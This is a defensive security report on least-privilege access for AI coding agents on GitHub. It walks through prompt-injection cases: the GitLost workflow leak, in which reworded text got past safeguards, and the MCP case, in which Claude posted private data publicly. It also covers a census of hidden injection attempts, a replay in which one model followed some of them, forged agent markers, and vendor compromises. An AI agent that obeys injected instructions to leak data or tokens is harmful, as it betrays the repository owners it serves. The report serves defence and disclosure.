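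The result is the same intersection, A ∩ U, that GitHub applies to user access tokens, where A is what the agent may do and U is what the person may do. Here, A comes from the service account's membership in projects, GitLab's term for the spaces that hold repositories. If Claude and Codex each had a service account, an administrator could add Claude's to 12 projects and Codex's to 5. Copilot's counterpart could have 40, and none of these choices would affect the others.

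Under composite identity, the developer's own permissions still limit an agent that has been granted too much access. This check applies to every project the agent tries to open. GitHub's requirement that a person have write permission has a similar effect in the repository where a session starts.

It does not make A narrow, though. GitLab organises projects into groups, and members of a group can access the projects inside it. An administrator could add every agent's service account to the company's top-level group, which would recreate the shared list with all 300 repositories on it. The intersection would then not protect the senior engineers with access to everything, because for them U is as wide as A.

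A company that stays on GitHub can give each agent a separate list of repositories by installing each vendor's own app. For example, it could install Claude's app on 12 repositories and Codex's on 5, and Copilot's list would no longer affect either. An owner who loses confidence in one vendor can suspend that vendor's app and leave the others running.

An agent added this way lacks some of what the partner agents inherit. GitHub's session protections do not automatically apply to an agent running on the vendor's servers, so the company has to find out what the vendor provides instead. The company also has to maintain several lists. Unless owners have blocked it, repository administrators may be able to add their own repositories to an app, so a list that began with 12 entries may grow.

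Some apps use an organisation's Copilot subscription under their own identity. GitHub applies the organisation's model policies, budgets and spending limits to these apps, and the organisation's owners can see which apps have this access. Each app is still installed separately, and the organisation can give each one a different set of repositories. This suggests that central governance doesn't require every agent to have the same repositories. The arrangement covers the use of language models and does not by itself provide the firewall or disposable machine that a hosted session gets.

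### The case for a shared list

GitHub presents central control as an advantage of running Claude and Codex on its platform, with enablement, policies and audit logs in one place. This helps when, for example, a team starts storing customer records in a repository that used to contain only test code. With a shared list, an owner can remove the repository once and no hosted agent can start there, whereas an owner with three separate lists would have to update each one and would probably forget the list for an agent the company tried out months ago. Equal protections also help because a security team can study one set of limits and apply what it learns to every partner agent.

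A shared list works well when the reason to exclude a repository concerns the repository itself. If a company wants to keep all AI agents out of its payment code, separate lists for each agent would only create more opportunities for error.

The arrangement is much weaker when the reason for approving the repositories concerns the vendor. A company may have approved Copilot for 40 repositories because it already had a contract with Microsoft, which is not a reason to approve agents from Anthropic or OpenAI. The repositories' maintainers may have agreed to Copilot, but an organisation owner can turn on Claude without anyone asking them again. Even a careful review of Claude goes out of date when somebody adds a 41st repository for Copilot, because Claude gets access to that one too and GitHub does not require a new decision.

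Leaving Claude off is a reasonable choice for a company that distrusts Anthropic altogether. But most companies will be like the one in the example, with 12 repositories where Claude is useful and 28 where nobody has asked for it. With a shared list, they have to choose between giving Claude no access and giving it access to more than three times as many repositories as it needs.

GitHub could keep the benefits of central control without forcing this choice by treating the shared list as a maximum and letting owners pick a subset of it for each agent. Claude could then access only the repositories on both lists, 12 in the example. Removing a repository from the shared list would still remove it from every agent, but adding one for Copilot would no longer give Claude access to it. Owners would have more settings to maintain, though a company that didn't want them could keep today's behavior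 by leaving each agent's subset equal to the full list.

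## What happens when an agent with wide access reads text written by outsiders?

Access that an agent doesn't need may sit unused for years, but it becomes dangerous when someone outside the organisation can influence how the agent uses it. In a public repository, that usually takes only a GitHub account. A stranger opens an issue, an agent reads it while holding the organisation's credentials, and the agent replies publicly. Through prompt injection, text in the issue can make the agent a "confused deputy" that uses its access on the stranger's behalf.

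Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send the data out. Malicious instructions can make an agent leak private data only when all three are present. For example, an agent that reads strangers' issues but can open only public repositories has no private data to leak, and one that reads private code but posts only in the same private repository shows the code only to people who can already read it.

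Someone who reviews permissions one at a time can easily miss the problem. Suppose a company has a public repository called docs and a private one called payroll. As before, A is what the agent may do and U is what the person steering it may do, in this case a stranger:

- A = {(docs, read), (docs, comment), (payroll, read)}
- U = {(docs, read), (docs, comment)}

An agent that can read payroll and comment in docs can copy payroll into a comment in docs. This risk is easy to miss when each permission is reviewed separately, because commenting in docs looks harmless when every stranger can do it, and reading payroll looks fairly safe when it changes nothing.

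### GitLost: a public workflow that could read private repositories

GitHub launched Agentic Workflows in 2026. A team describes a recurring task in ordinary language, GitHub's software turns the description into a GitHub Actions workflow, and an agent running on Claude or Copilot carries it out. In March, GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) warned that an agent under prompt injection could search its environment for credentials and publish them in issues, pull requests or comments. GitHub's first protection was to isolate the agent in a container, with a firewall on its internet access and a gateway between it and its tools. The firewall does little to stop the agent from publishing credentials in a GitHub comment, though, because posting comments is often the workflow's job.

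In July, Levi, in *GitLost*, showed how such a workflow could publish the contents of a private repository. Levi works at Noma Security, an AI security company, which had tested a workflow with these settings:

- It started when an issue in a public repository was assigned to someone.
- It read the issue's title and body.
- It could post a comment in response.
- It could read other repositories in the organisation, including private ones.

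Noma's researchers opened an issue that resembled an ordinary request from a sales executive. An automation assigned the issue, which started the agent, and the agent posted a public comment. According to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026), the comment contained the README files (project introductions) of one private and one public repository. The researchers had also targeted a third repository, which was public and had no README.

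Noma ran this demonstration in its own repositories, and a README rarely contains a company's most sensitive information. But the workflow had general read access to the private repository, so its permissions would not have protected the code there.

GitHub had safeguards intended to stop the agent from doing this, but Levi tried variations until a small change of wording got past them. The safeguards relied on the model detecting a bad request, and the workflow's credential allowed the leak whenever the model didn't.

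Checking the permissions of whoever triggered the agent would not necessarily have helped either. A stranger wrote the text, but a trusted automation started the workflow by assigning the issue. An agent that checked only who had assigned the issue would have found nothing wrong. Levi reports that the attack also worked with other triggers.

By default, Agentic Workflows can read only their own repository and public ones, according to GitHub's documentation as of May 2026. Reading any other private repository requires an additional personal access token or GitHub App, so whoever sets up a workflow like Noma's has to supply a broader credential. A separate setting can limit which repositories the agent may open, but it defaults to everything the credential covers. A developer who adds a token for all of a company's repositories, perhaps to read one shared file, therefore gives the agent access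 to all of them unless they change that setting.

GitHub also filters what an agent sees in public repositories. By default, the agent sees only "approved" content, which GitHub defines mainly as content from a repository's owners, members and collaborators. The filter should have hidden a stranger's issue from the agent in Noma's test, but it is unclear whether it was active then, or whether the issue's author counted as trusted because Noma controlled the repositories. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains that the filter can only narrow the access that a workflow's credentials allow. Maintainers also have a reason to relax the filter, since an agent needs to see strangers' issues to sort them.

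### GitHub's response to GitLost

Noma told GitHub about the problem before publishing it. On 8 July, The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported that there was no code fix, and that GitHub had not added Noma's proposed documentation note warning teams about sharing keys between repositories. Later that month, Forkast reported that GitHub had updated its documentation to describe the vulnerable configuration. GitHub had not published a security advisory or requested a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws. Forkast concluded that the underlying problem remained unaddressed.

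GitHub also seems to have made a technical change. Its *feat* (2026), a pull request merged on 12 July, added a setting that lets workflows send private information to public places. The setting makes exceptions to two restrictions that the gateway otherwise applies. One appears to confine some workflows to public repositories, and the other takes account of who can see the place where the agent is writing. The workflow's author can turn off both restrictions or exempt particular tools, although a strict mode rejects the blanket exemption.

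The pull request does not mention GitLost, and GitHub does not appear to have publicly connected the two. If the restrictions work as described, a workflow like Noma's should now fail unless its author has deliberately allowed private information to flow out. A company that uses Agentic Workflows should check that its version includes these restrictions and search its workflows for exemptions.

### The GitHub MCP case: one developer's token

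A demonstration in May 2025 had already produced the same kind of leak without an organisation-wide credential or an unattended workflow. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) described a developer who connects Claude Desktop, Anthropic's chat application, to GitHub through GitHub's MCP server. The server works with the user's account, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explained, so the agent could reach the developer's private repositories as well as the public ones.

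The researchers created a public repository for a simple game and several private repositories. They placed a malicious issue in the public repository and then, acting as the developer, asked Claude to look at that repository's open issues. Claude read the private repositories and put information from them in a pull request on the public one. It included details of private projects, the demonstration user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

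| | GitLost | GitHub MCP case |
|---|---|---|
| Credential | One with access to other repositories in the organisation | The developer's own |
| What started the agent | An automation assigned an issue | The developer asked about open issues |
| Where the private data went | A public comment | A public pull request |
| What leaked | One private repository's README | Project details, a salary and relocation plans |

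Limiting the agent to A ∩ U would not have prevented this leak, because GitHub would have calculated U for the developer, who was allowed to read the private repositories and write to the public one. It would not have considered the permissions of the stranger who was steering the agent. A user access token keeps people from exceeding their own rights through an agent, but an outsider who steers the agent can still use those rights.

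By default, Claude Desktop asked the user to confirm each action. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reported that users could avoid the leak by checking actions carefully, but the researchers suspected that many people chose to always allow them. Their demonstration used Claude 4 Opus, a leading model at the time, so the failure was not due to an obviously weak model.

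Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not fix the problem just by changing its server. The developer's credential permitted every request the agent made, and the server's code worked as intended. The company recommended restricting agents to the repositories they need and gave an example rule that allows only one repository per session. Invariant Labs had a commercial interest because it offered software to enforce such rules, but the permissions themselves justify the advice, and following it does not require the company's product.

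In August, GitHub (2025) began scanning for secrets in data that passes between its MCP server and public repositories. This can stop an agent from publishing a password or an access token. But the scan looks only for secrets, so it would probably have missed the salary and the relocation plans, and it would not recognise most private source code.

When Claude and Codex run as partner agents on GitHub, they can access only one repository per session by default. This limit guards against this kind of leak unless an administrator gives the agent wider access.

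### A census of hidden instructions

GitLost and the MCP case show that these leaks are possible, but not how often anyone attempts them. For *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) of the security company Radware searched public GitHub for attempts. They looked for text that a person cannot see on GitHub's website but that an agent receives.

The researchers collected every public issue and pull request created from June to September 2026, about 95 million in all. They added about 48 million older issues and pull requests, comments and reviews from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity, and scanned 142.7 million items in total.

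The researchers first searched for 3,721 suspicious phrases. In a month of GitHub activity, this produced 123 candidates after initial filtering, but 116 were false alarms, often from people discussing prompt injection or testing defences against it. The researchers therefore looked for concealed text instead, searching issues, pull requests and comments for HTML comments, which are notes in a page's source that GitHub does not display.

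Most hidden text is harmless. Projects use it for instructions in forms and for markers that their software reads. The researchers removed routine markers automatically, then used one language model to screen what remained and a stronger model to check anything the first had flagged. Next, they compared the hidden text with each repository's templates, because GitHub copies these into new issues and pull requests, which can make the project's text look as if the item's author wrote it. Finally, reviewers checked every remaining item by hand.

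| Stage | Items remaining |
|---|---|
| All issues, pull requests and comments | 142,716,078 |
| Items with hidden text, after removing routine markers | 4,902,477 |
| Items the first model flagged | 34,448 |
| Items the stronger model kept | 13,141 |
| Items left after the template check | 5,251 |
| Items the reviewers confirmed | 2,281 |

The stronger model labeled 1,019 of the remaining items as attacks, but manual review confirmed only 32 of them. The reviewers found another 11 attacks among items that the model had classified as attempts to influence an agent's writing. A company that relied on this model alone would have received mostly false alarms and missed a quarter of the confirmed attacks.

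The 2,281 findings came from 435 repositories, and most were not hostile:

| Purpose | Findings | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating a project's own agents | 1,519 | An agent claims a task so that other agents skip it |
| Influencing what an agent writes | 374 | A team asks Copilot to review its code in Japanese |
| Restricting or identifying agents | 345 | A project tells contributors' agents to leave part of a form to a person |
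| Attacking someone else's agent | 43 | An issue tries to make an agent reveal its token |

Nakibly and Babo counted text as an attack only if it tried to make another party's agent act against that party's interests. They excluded owners' tests of their own agents and harmless tests that were clearly identifiable as tests.

### Whom the 43 attacks targeted

About one in every 3.3 million items was an attack. Of the 43 attacks, 39 were in issues, which outsiders can easily create. Twenty-four attacks addressed a specific type of agent that the project ran: 17 were aimed at agents that sort new issues, five at agents in continuous-integration workflows and two at code-review agents. The other 19 addressed any coding agent that might read the text.

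Nineteen attacks targeted repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or the software company Elastic. In nine of them, the attacker named tools or output fields that the target agent used. Nakibly and Babo infer that these attackers had read the project's workflow files before writing to its agent.

Nineteen of the attacks were attempts to steal secrets, such as an agent's GITHUB_TOKEN. Sixteen were attempts to use an agent for some other purpose, but 11 of these came from one account that posted the same request in its own repositories for visiting agents to promote its projects. The remaining eight were attempts to falsify an agent's decision, for example by making it report that an issue had passed a security check.

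Some attackers may have been security researchers. Six attacks sent data to services that researchers often use to confirm that an exploit works, and several targets had programmes that pay people for finding flaws. Nakibly and Babo counted these as attacks anyway, because such services can receive real secrets.

When the researchers checked again on 10 November, the text of 34 of the 43 attacks was still online and intact. Only one of the targeted projects had removed an attack itself. Some maintainers had closed the issues, but closing an issue doesn't delete its text, so another agent may read it later.

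The researchers also checked the READMEs of two million popular repositories. They found attacks in four, but two of those repositories were renamed copies, so there were only two distinct sets of instructions. They found none in another 250,000 READMEs from newly created repositories. Such low numbers make sense because a README's author usually belongs to the project, whereas a stranger can write an issue.

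The true number of attacks must be higher than the census found. It covered only hidden text, so it would not have counted an issue like GitLost's, where the instructions were in the visible body. It also left out private repositories, source code, commit messages and the instruction files that agents read. Its coverage of comments was thin, since in August 2026 GH Archive held only about 2% of the issue volume that the researchers' own crawl recorded. The classifiers may also have discarded real attacks before any person saw them. The census therefore cannot show how common prompt injection is on GitHub overall, or how often it succeeds.

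### Markers that a stranger could forge

The most common use of hidden text, coordinating work, may also create new opportunities for attackers. Agents or their tools used hidden comments this way in 178 projects. In one project, an agent posts a comment claiming a task, waits eight seconds and reads the thread again. The agent that posted first gets the task. Insiders and the projects' own bots wrote about 97% of these coordination comments.

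Anyone who can comment in a public thread can type the same marker an agent would. If the program that reads the marker checks only the text, it will obey a stranger as it would another agent. The agent that reads the marker then becomes a confused deputy, meaning it uses its own permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. The stranger doesn't need to trick the language model to make this happen.

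A forged claim might only stop other agents from working on a bug. But Nakibly and Babo found 47 markers in 10 projects that recorded that a change was approved or ready to merge, or that a check was skipped. If software accepts such a marker as permission, forging one could let a harmful change through.

The researchers did not examine whether these projects' software checked who had written each marker, so they cannot say how many were vulnerable. They saw no attacker copy a marker that a project used. But the rate of these coordination markers rose from 1.9 per million new issues and pull requests in June to 10.1 per million in September, while attacks showed no clear trend.

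### Replaying the attacks on five models

Nakibly and Babo tested whether the attacks could work by replaying all 43 on five models. Each model played the type of agent that the attack had targeted and could request four actions: run a command, read a file, add a label or post a comment. The researchers recorded these requests but did not execute them. They ran each item on each model once with its hidden text and once without it, for a total of 430 runs.

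| Model | Followed the attack | Gave no answer | Pointed out the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 16 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 22 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Luna, OpenAI's smaller and faster model, followed eight of the 43 attacks (19%), seven fully and one in part. Seven of the eight targeted agents that sort issues. Luna followed four of the eight attempts to falsify a decision and four of the 19 attempts to steal secrets. This matters because a company that runs an agent on every new issue has good reason to choose a fast, cheap model. Claude Haiku 5.5 is also small but followed none of the attacks, so size alone does not determine whether a model follows them.

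The other four models had no failures, which is encouraging, but each was tested only once against each attack. If the attacks were independent samples, a model with no failures in 43 tries could still have a true failure rate of almost 7%, at the 95% confidence level. Real attackers can also revise their text after a failure, as Levi did with GitLost.

Agents that resisted an attack did not always finish their task. Claude Opus 5.5 gave no answer in 22 runs with the hidden text, compared with six without it. An agent that stops working has not leaked anything, but an outsider who can make it stop can disrupt a project that depends on it.

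No model followed an attack once the researchers had removed the HTML comments. This was almost inevitable, because the census selected attacks whose instructions were hidden in those comments. The result supports filters such as the one GitHub uses for Copilot cloud agent, but only against hidden text. A visible request like GitLost's would pass through. Removing every hidden comment would also break markers and notices that projects use legitimately, so Nakibly and Babo recommend filtering text by its author.

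An offline replay also differs from running a live agent. The researchers used their own short instructions instead of each project's actual setup, which might have had better or worse defences. They judged only the model's first response, so an attack that needed several steps could have failed later or gone further. The 19% figure shows that one current model will follow some real attacks, but it does not estimate how often attacks on GitHub succeed.

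### Rare attacks and wide access

A company could reasonably object that one attack in 3.3 million items is too rare to worry about. At that rate, a project that receives 10,000 issues, pull requests and comments a year would receive one hidden attack every 330 years on average. Even if the census missed 99% of attacks, the average would be one every three years or slightly more, and the agent might well ignore it.

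But the average rate is misleading for a prominent project. Google's Gemini CLI repository received four of the hidden attacks in less than six months. Attackers choose their targets, and they can usually read a public repository's workflow files to look for an agent that appears to have a powerful credential. Giving an agent more access could therefore make an attack more likely as well as more harmful.

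The possible harm also depends on the agent's access, so it can vary widely even when the attack rate is the same. Suppose two companies use the same model to sort public issues, and the same malicious issue fools both agents. One company's agent can only read public issues and add labels, so the result is a wrong label that someone corrects. The other company's agent has a token for all 300 of the company's repositories and can post comments, so a stranger may be able to make it post private code publicly. One such leak could do more damage than years of wrong labels, and it is hard to undo once someone has copied the comment.

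Neither the census nor the replay measured what real agents could access. For the company whose agent only adds labels, the low attack rate is a good reason not to spend much on further protection. The other company can't rely on the low rate in the same way, but it can remove most of the danger by taking away the token. That would not protect either company from an attacker who compromised the agent's vendor, because the attacker would not need to write an issue.

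## What does an organisation trust when it connects a vendor's agent?

An intruder who breaks into an agent's vendor can use the access that customers gave the agent, without having to fool a model. A company that connects a vendor's agent therefore relies on the vendor's sign-in system, servers and software updates. It also relies on whoever runs the language model and on the makers of any add-ons. What an intruder gains depends on which of these fails:

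| Link | What an intruder there could do |
|---|---|
| The vendor's accounts and sign-in | Start the agent as any user whose account the intruder takes over, in the repositories that user has connected |
| The vendor's servers and stored keys | With an app's private key, do whatever the app may do, for every customer that installed it |
| The vendor's software updates | Run code on each machine that installs the update, using the credentials stored there |
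| The model provider | Read the code sent to the model and, by changing the model's answers, steer the agent within its session scope |
| Add-ons | Use the add-on's own credentials and any others it can read on the machine |

The company also trusts its code host, which can read and change everything it stores. The newsletter tl;dr sec reports that the security company Wiz found a flaw in GitHub.com that let people with permission to push code run their own programs on GitHub's systems. The company accepted the risk of relying on GitHub when it moved its code there, but each outside agent adds new risks.

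### From a help forum to OpenAI's internal code

ChatGPT users can connect Codex to GitHub, so anyone who takes over such an account can also use Codex on the connected repositories. In *Hacking OpenAI* (2026), rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, three researchers at the security company Hacktron, describe doing this to OpenAI on 25 July 2026. They took over several employees' ChatGPT accounts and used one employee's Codex to open a pull request in OpenAI's internal monorepo, a single repository that holds many projects.

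Two flaws together let attackers take over the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of people who had used those accounts to log in to OpenAI's public help forum. The first flaw was in an image-processing library used by Discourse, the forum's software, and it gave the attackers control of the forum. The second was a misconfiguration in OpenAI's sign-in system that let whoever controlled the forum take over the accounts. The victims did not have to click anything (Plumb, 2026, *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*).

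| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 July | The researchers start examining how Discourse handles uploaded images |
| 25 July, 05:00–06:00 | They gain control of the forum |
| 25 July, 08:00–10:00 | They report the problem to OpenAI |
| 25 July, 13:30–15:30 | They enter employee accounts, open the pull request, update their report and stop testing |
| 25 July, 22:49 | OpenAI confirms that it has fixed its side |

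OpenAI's confirmation came about 14 hours after the first report and seven hours after the researchers stopped. Discourse had its own fix ready two days later. On 1 September, OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500. It said the award covered only the flaw on its side, because its bounty programme excluded testing of the forum. OpenAI does not appear to have described the sign-in flaw publicly.

Plumb reported that the researchers opened one harmless pull request to prove they could reach the repository, but did not read OpenAI's source code or test how much further they could go. They believe they could also have reached Slack and email through the employees' accounts, but this is untested.

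OpenAI's customers were also at risk. According to rootxharsh and colleagues, the flaws exposed any user who logged in to the forum. If a developer at another company had asked a question there and had connected Codex to their employer's private code, an intruder could have reached that code through the developer's account. Nobody appears to have published how many such accounts there were, or how many repositories they could reach.

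Limiting Codex to the permissions that the app and the user both have would not have stopped the intruder, because anyone who takes over a user's account gains that user's permissions. The intruder's requests would reach GitHub as ordinary requests from an authorised app acting for a real employee.

The attack also took less effort than its length suggests. The researchers had practised on their own Discourse forum, where Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 gained control after working alone for four hours, according to Plumb. A vendor therefore has to expect small teams to find ways in through software that its customers have never heard of.

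### One key for every customer

Hacktron's researchers had to take over accounts one by one, but an intruder who reaches a vendor's server may find a credential that works for every customer.

CodeRabbit, which uses AI to review pull requests, kept the private key of its GitHub App on its production servers. In January 2025, a researcher at Kudelski Security found that one of CodeRabbit's code-analysis tools ran outside its sandbox, so a customer's pull request could run code on a server that held the key. With that key, an intruder could create installation tokens for any customer. *How We Exploited CodeRabbit* (Amiet, 2025) reports that customers had installed the app more than 80,000 times and that CodeRabbit's website advertised a million repositories in review. That million probably included some on GitLab and other hosts, which the GitHub key could not access.

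The app could write to code, issues and pull requests, so an intruder could have copied private repositories or pushed changes to them. They could also have replaced a project's downloadable files, even if a rule protected the main branch. But the app had no permission to change workflows, so an intruder could not have edited a customer's release script directly. Amiet notes that write access to the code could still make an already vulnerable workflow easier to exploit.

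None of this appears to have happened to a customer. Amiet used a free trial and a private repository created for the test, looked at a few files on the server, tried the key on a couple of installations and listed CodeRabbit's own private repositories. CodeRabbit found no evidence that anyone had accessed customer data. It disabled the tool within an hour of the report, replaced its secrets within three hours and moved the tool into the sandbox within 12 hours, according to CodeRabbit's *Our response to the January 2025 Kudelski Security vulnerability disclosure* (2025). Kudelski and CodeRabbit published their accounts in August, seven months later.

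CodeRabbit's AI commented on the test pull request that it had found a critical security risk, but the server ran the code anyway.

Another code-review vendor, Qodo, had a similar weakness. In *How We Exploited Qodo*, Amiet (2026) described running code on the server behind Qodo's GitHub App and obtaining an administrator's key to the company's Amazon cloud account. Here too, an attacker could have gained write access to customers' repositories.

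A vendor can reduce the damage by giving each task a separate credential. SecurityWeek reported that BeyondTrust, a security company, found a flaw in Codex that let an attacker retrieve authentication tokens from a task's container. BeyondTrust reported the flaw to OpenAI in December 2025, and OpenAI fixed it. Unlike CodeRabbit's key, such a token would not expose every customer's code, but it may still expose many repositories if its user has broad access. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), an attacker who could write to a shared repository might also have collected tokens from several of its users.

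If a vendor's key leaks, customers can do little except suspend or uninstall the app. Only the vendor can delete the key, and GitHub's bulk revocation service does not list app private keys among the types it accepts.

### Updates that carry someone else's code

Even if an agent runs on a developer's laptop and stores all its credentials there, the organisation still has to trust the vendor, because the vendor can change the agent's software at any time. An intruder who controls an update can run code on any machine where developers install it.

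In July 2025, an intruder added malicious code to the Visual Studio Code extension for Amazon Q, a coding assistant from Amazon Web Services (AWS). The intruder used a GitHub token that AWS kept in the settings of its build service. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the token had more access than it needed and could write to the extension's public repository. AWS's release process then automatically included the code in a release.

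The code, which contained instructions to wipe the user's machine and delete cloud resources, entered the repository on 13 July and reached users in version 1.84.0 on 17 July. AWS discovered it on 23 July, after outside researchers raised the alarm, and released a clean version the next day, according to Daily Security Review's *Amazon Q Developer Extension Compromised to Include Data-Wiping Commands*. AWS found that a syntax error had stopped the code from running, so it changed nothing in customers' systems. Without that error, it could have done as much damage as each developer's credentials allowed. AWS did not say in its bulletin how many installations were affected.

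Cline, an open-source coding agent, had a release incident in February 2026 that began with an agent on its own repository. Cline had set up a workflow that used Claude to sort new issues. Any GitHub user could start it, and Claude could run commands. The workflow had permission only to read the repository and write to issues, but it shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the workflow that published new versions of Cline. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explained that an outsider who gained control of Claude could therefore tamper with the publishing workflow and obtain its publishing credentials.

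Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the flaw on 1 January. Cline did not act until Khan made the flaw public on 9 February. The company then removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began to replace its credentials, but it deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry it uses to distribute its command-line tool. On 17 February, someone used the token Cline should have deleted to publish an altered version of the tool.

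The altered version also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program, but was otherwise the same as the previous release. It was available for about eight hours. The security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads in that time, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. Cline found no sign that anyone had taken user data or altered its source code, and its editor extensions were unaffected. The outcome was mild only because the intruder chose a harmless program, when they could have used the same token to publish one that stole every GitHub credential on those machines.

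Cline has since stopped using long-lived npm tokens. Each new version comes with a signed record, called a provenance attestation, that links it to a workflow run and source commit. A customer who checks these records could detect a release published with a stolen token. The same check would not have caught the malicious code in Amazon Q, which was in the official repository and went through the official release process. Attackers may also be able to produce valid records. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Affected by Supply Chain Attack Involving Malicious TanStack Packages* says the malware in a later npm attack could reportedly do so.

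That attack, in May 2026, also reached OpenAI. Attackers had published malicious versions of TanStack, a set of open-source tools for building web applications. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack* reports that they compromised two OpenAI employees' devices and took credentials from internal code repositories. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had altered its software. It still replaced the certificates that show its Mac applications are genuine and asked users to update by 12 June, according to its *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026).

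### Add-ons and the model provider

Agents often load extra tools, such as MCP servers. A tool running on a developer's machine may be able to read credentials unrelated to its job. AWS disclosed in *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) that a malicious project could make Amazon Q's plugins run commands as soon as a developer opened the project and agreed to trust it. Amazon now requires the user's approval before any MCP server starts and limits which of the machine's settings these servers can read, according to The Next Web's *A single config file in a cloned repository*. Those settings can include passwords and keys.

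The model provider usually has no credential for the customer's repositories, but it receives the code that the agent sends, and its model determines the agent's next action. An intruder who could alter the model's output could therefore steer every agent that uses the model. The result would resemble prompt injection. Session limits would still apply, but removing hidden comments or ignoring strangers' issues would not help.

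None of the incidents here began at the model provider. CodeRabbit's server held keys for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, but those keys only allow someone to use the models at CodeRabbit's expense and give no access to repositories.

### What customers could have changed

No customer could have repaired OpenAI's sign-in system or moved CodeRabbit's key off its server. Customers could only have limited what an intruder gained:

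| Case | Settings that would have limited the damage | What customers could not control |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Connecting Codex to fewer repositories, and ChatGPT to fewer other services | OpenAI's sign-in system and forum |
| CodeRabbit | Installing the app only on selected repositories | Where CodeRabbit kept its key, and which permissions its app requested |
| Amazon Q | Delaying updates, and running the agent in a sandbox | The access of AWS's build token |
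| Cline | Delaying updates, and blocking scripts that run during installation | Cline's workflows and publishing token |

When the vendor holds the credential, the most useful setting is the choice of which repositories its app can access. If a company with 300 repositories installs a review app on 20 of them, an intruder with the app's key can read only those 20. The setting would have helped less in a case like OpenAI's, because GitHub's permissions cover a whole repository and a monorepo keeps many projects in a single repository.

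A ruleset that requires review can stop an intruder from merging a change, but Plumb points out that such rules do not limit what a compromised identity can read. For a company mainly worried about losing its source code, a required review is no substitute for removing the repository from the list of those the agent can access.

Waiting a day before installing updates would have avoided the altered version of Cline, and waiting two weeks would have avoided Amazon Q's as well. But the same wait would also delay security fixes, including the one for Amazon Q's plugins. A sensible policy would delay routine updates by a week or two and let security fixes through after a quick check.

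### Counting the parties that hold a credential

One way to compare the places where an agent can run is to count the outside parties that store a usable credential for the customer's repositories or whose software can read one.

| Where the agent runs | Outside parties with a usable credential | What one stolen credential can reach |
|---|---|---|
| The code host's servers | One, the host | By default, one repository for one session |
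| The vendor's servers | Two, the host and the vendor | The user's connected repositories or, with an app's key, those of every customer |
| A developer's laptop | The host, the agent's maker and the maker of each add-on | Everything the developer can reach |

When Claude or Codex runs on GitHub, GitHub provides the machine and issues the credential, so the organisation still has to trust only one company. This assumes that Anthropic and OpenAI do not hold the private keys of the apps their agents act through, and GitHub does not appear to have said who does. People start these agents from their GitHub accounts, so a hijacked ChatGPT account should not be enough to start Codex there. With GitHub's agent apps, the organisation can have to trust two companies, because these apps may connect back to their makers' systems.

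When agents run on their vendors' servers, each additional vendor adds at least one party that the company must trust. A company that connects three vendors' hosted agents has to trust four parties, and a failure at any of them can expose its code. Vendors are also attractive targets, because access to 80,000 installations may be worth much more to an intruder than one small company's code.

When an agent runs on a developer's laptop, the credential never has to leave the building, but software from several makers may be able to read the developer's credentials. If the agent has three add-ons from different makers, the organisation has to trust five parties, including the host. A sandbox reduces that number if it keeps the credentials away from the add-ons. The organisation's own servers can be safer than a laptop, because an administrator can give the agent a token with narrow permissions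 and keep every other credential off the machine.

Erik Avakian, a former security chief for the state of Pennsylvania, told Plumb that companies should start with the credential, not the agent. That makes sense because the same agent can involve one outside party or five, depending on where it runs. For payment code, the code host is usually the best of the three places to run an agent, since it can already read the code. A vendor's hosted agent is easier to justify for repositories whose contents the company could lose without serious harm.

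## How narrow should an agent's access be?

Wherever an agent runs, the damage from a malicious issue, a stolen key or a mistake depends on what the agent's credential allows. Least privilege limits that damage by granting only the access a task needs. To apply it, an administrator has to decide which repositories the agent can open, which actions it can take in each, how long its access lasts, and which outside systems it can contact.

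Many teams restrict who may start an agent but leave its permissions at the defaults. *GHAgentCI* (2026) covers 9,265 GitHub workflows that run coding agents. Of those that an issue or comment can trigger, 85% restrict who can trigger them, but only 19% explicitly declare what the agent's token may do. The others rely on default permissions, which may be broader than the job requires.

### Grants for three common jobs

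| Decision | Labelling issues | Reviewing pull requests | Implementing a feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repositories | The one that receives the issues | The one that receives the pull requests | The one it changes, plus read access to named repositories it depends on |
| Actions | Read issues, add labels | Read code, comment on pull requests | Read code, run commands, push to one branch, open a draft pull request |
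| GitHub permissions | Issues: write | Contents: read; Pull requests: write | Contents: write; Pull requests: write; Issues: read |
| Duration | One workflow job | One workflow job | One session of an hour or less |
| Outside systems | Only the language model | Only the language model | The model and the package registries that the build uses |

The access granted for a feature resembles an example in OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), in which a developer gives an agent a bug to fix in a company's private code. The agent can read the code, run company-approved tests and propose its fix as a draft pull request, but someone else has to merge it.

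None of the three jobs needs GitHub's "Workflows" permission. GitHub keeps it separate from "Contents", which covers the rest of the code, so an agent can write a feature without being able to edit the scripts that build and publish the software. If a feature needs a new build step, a person can add it.

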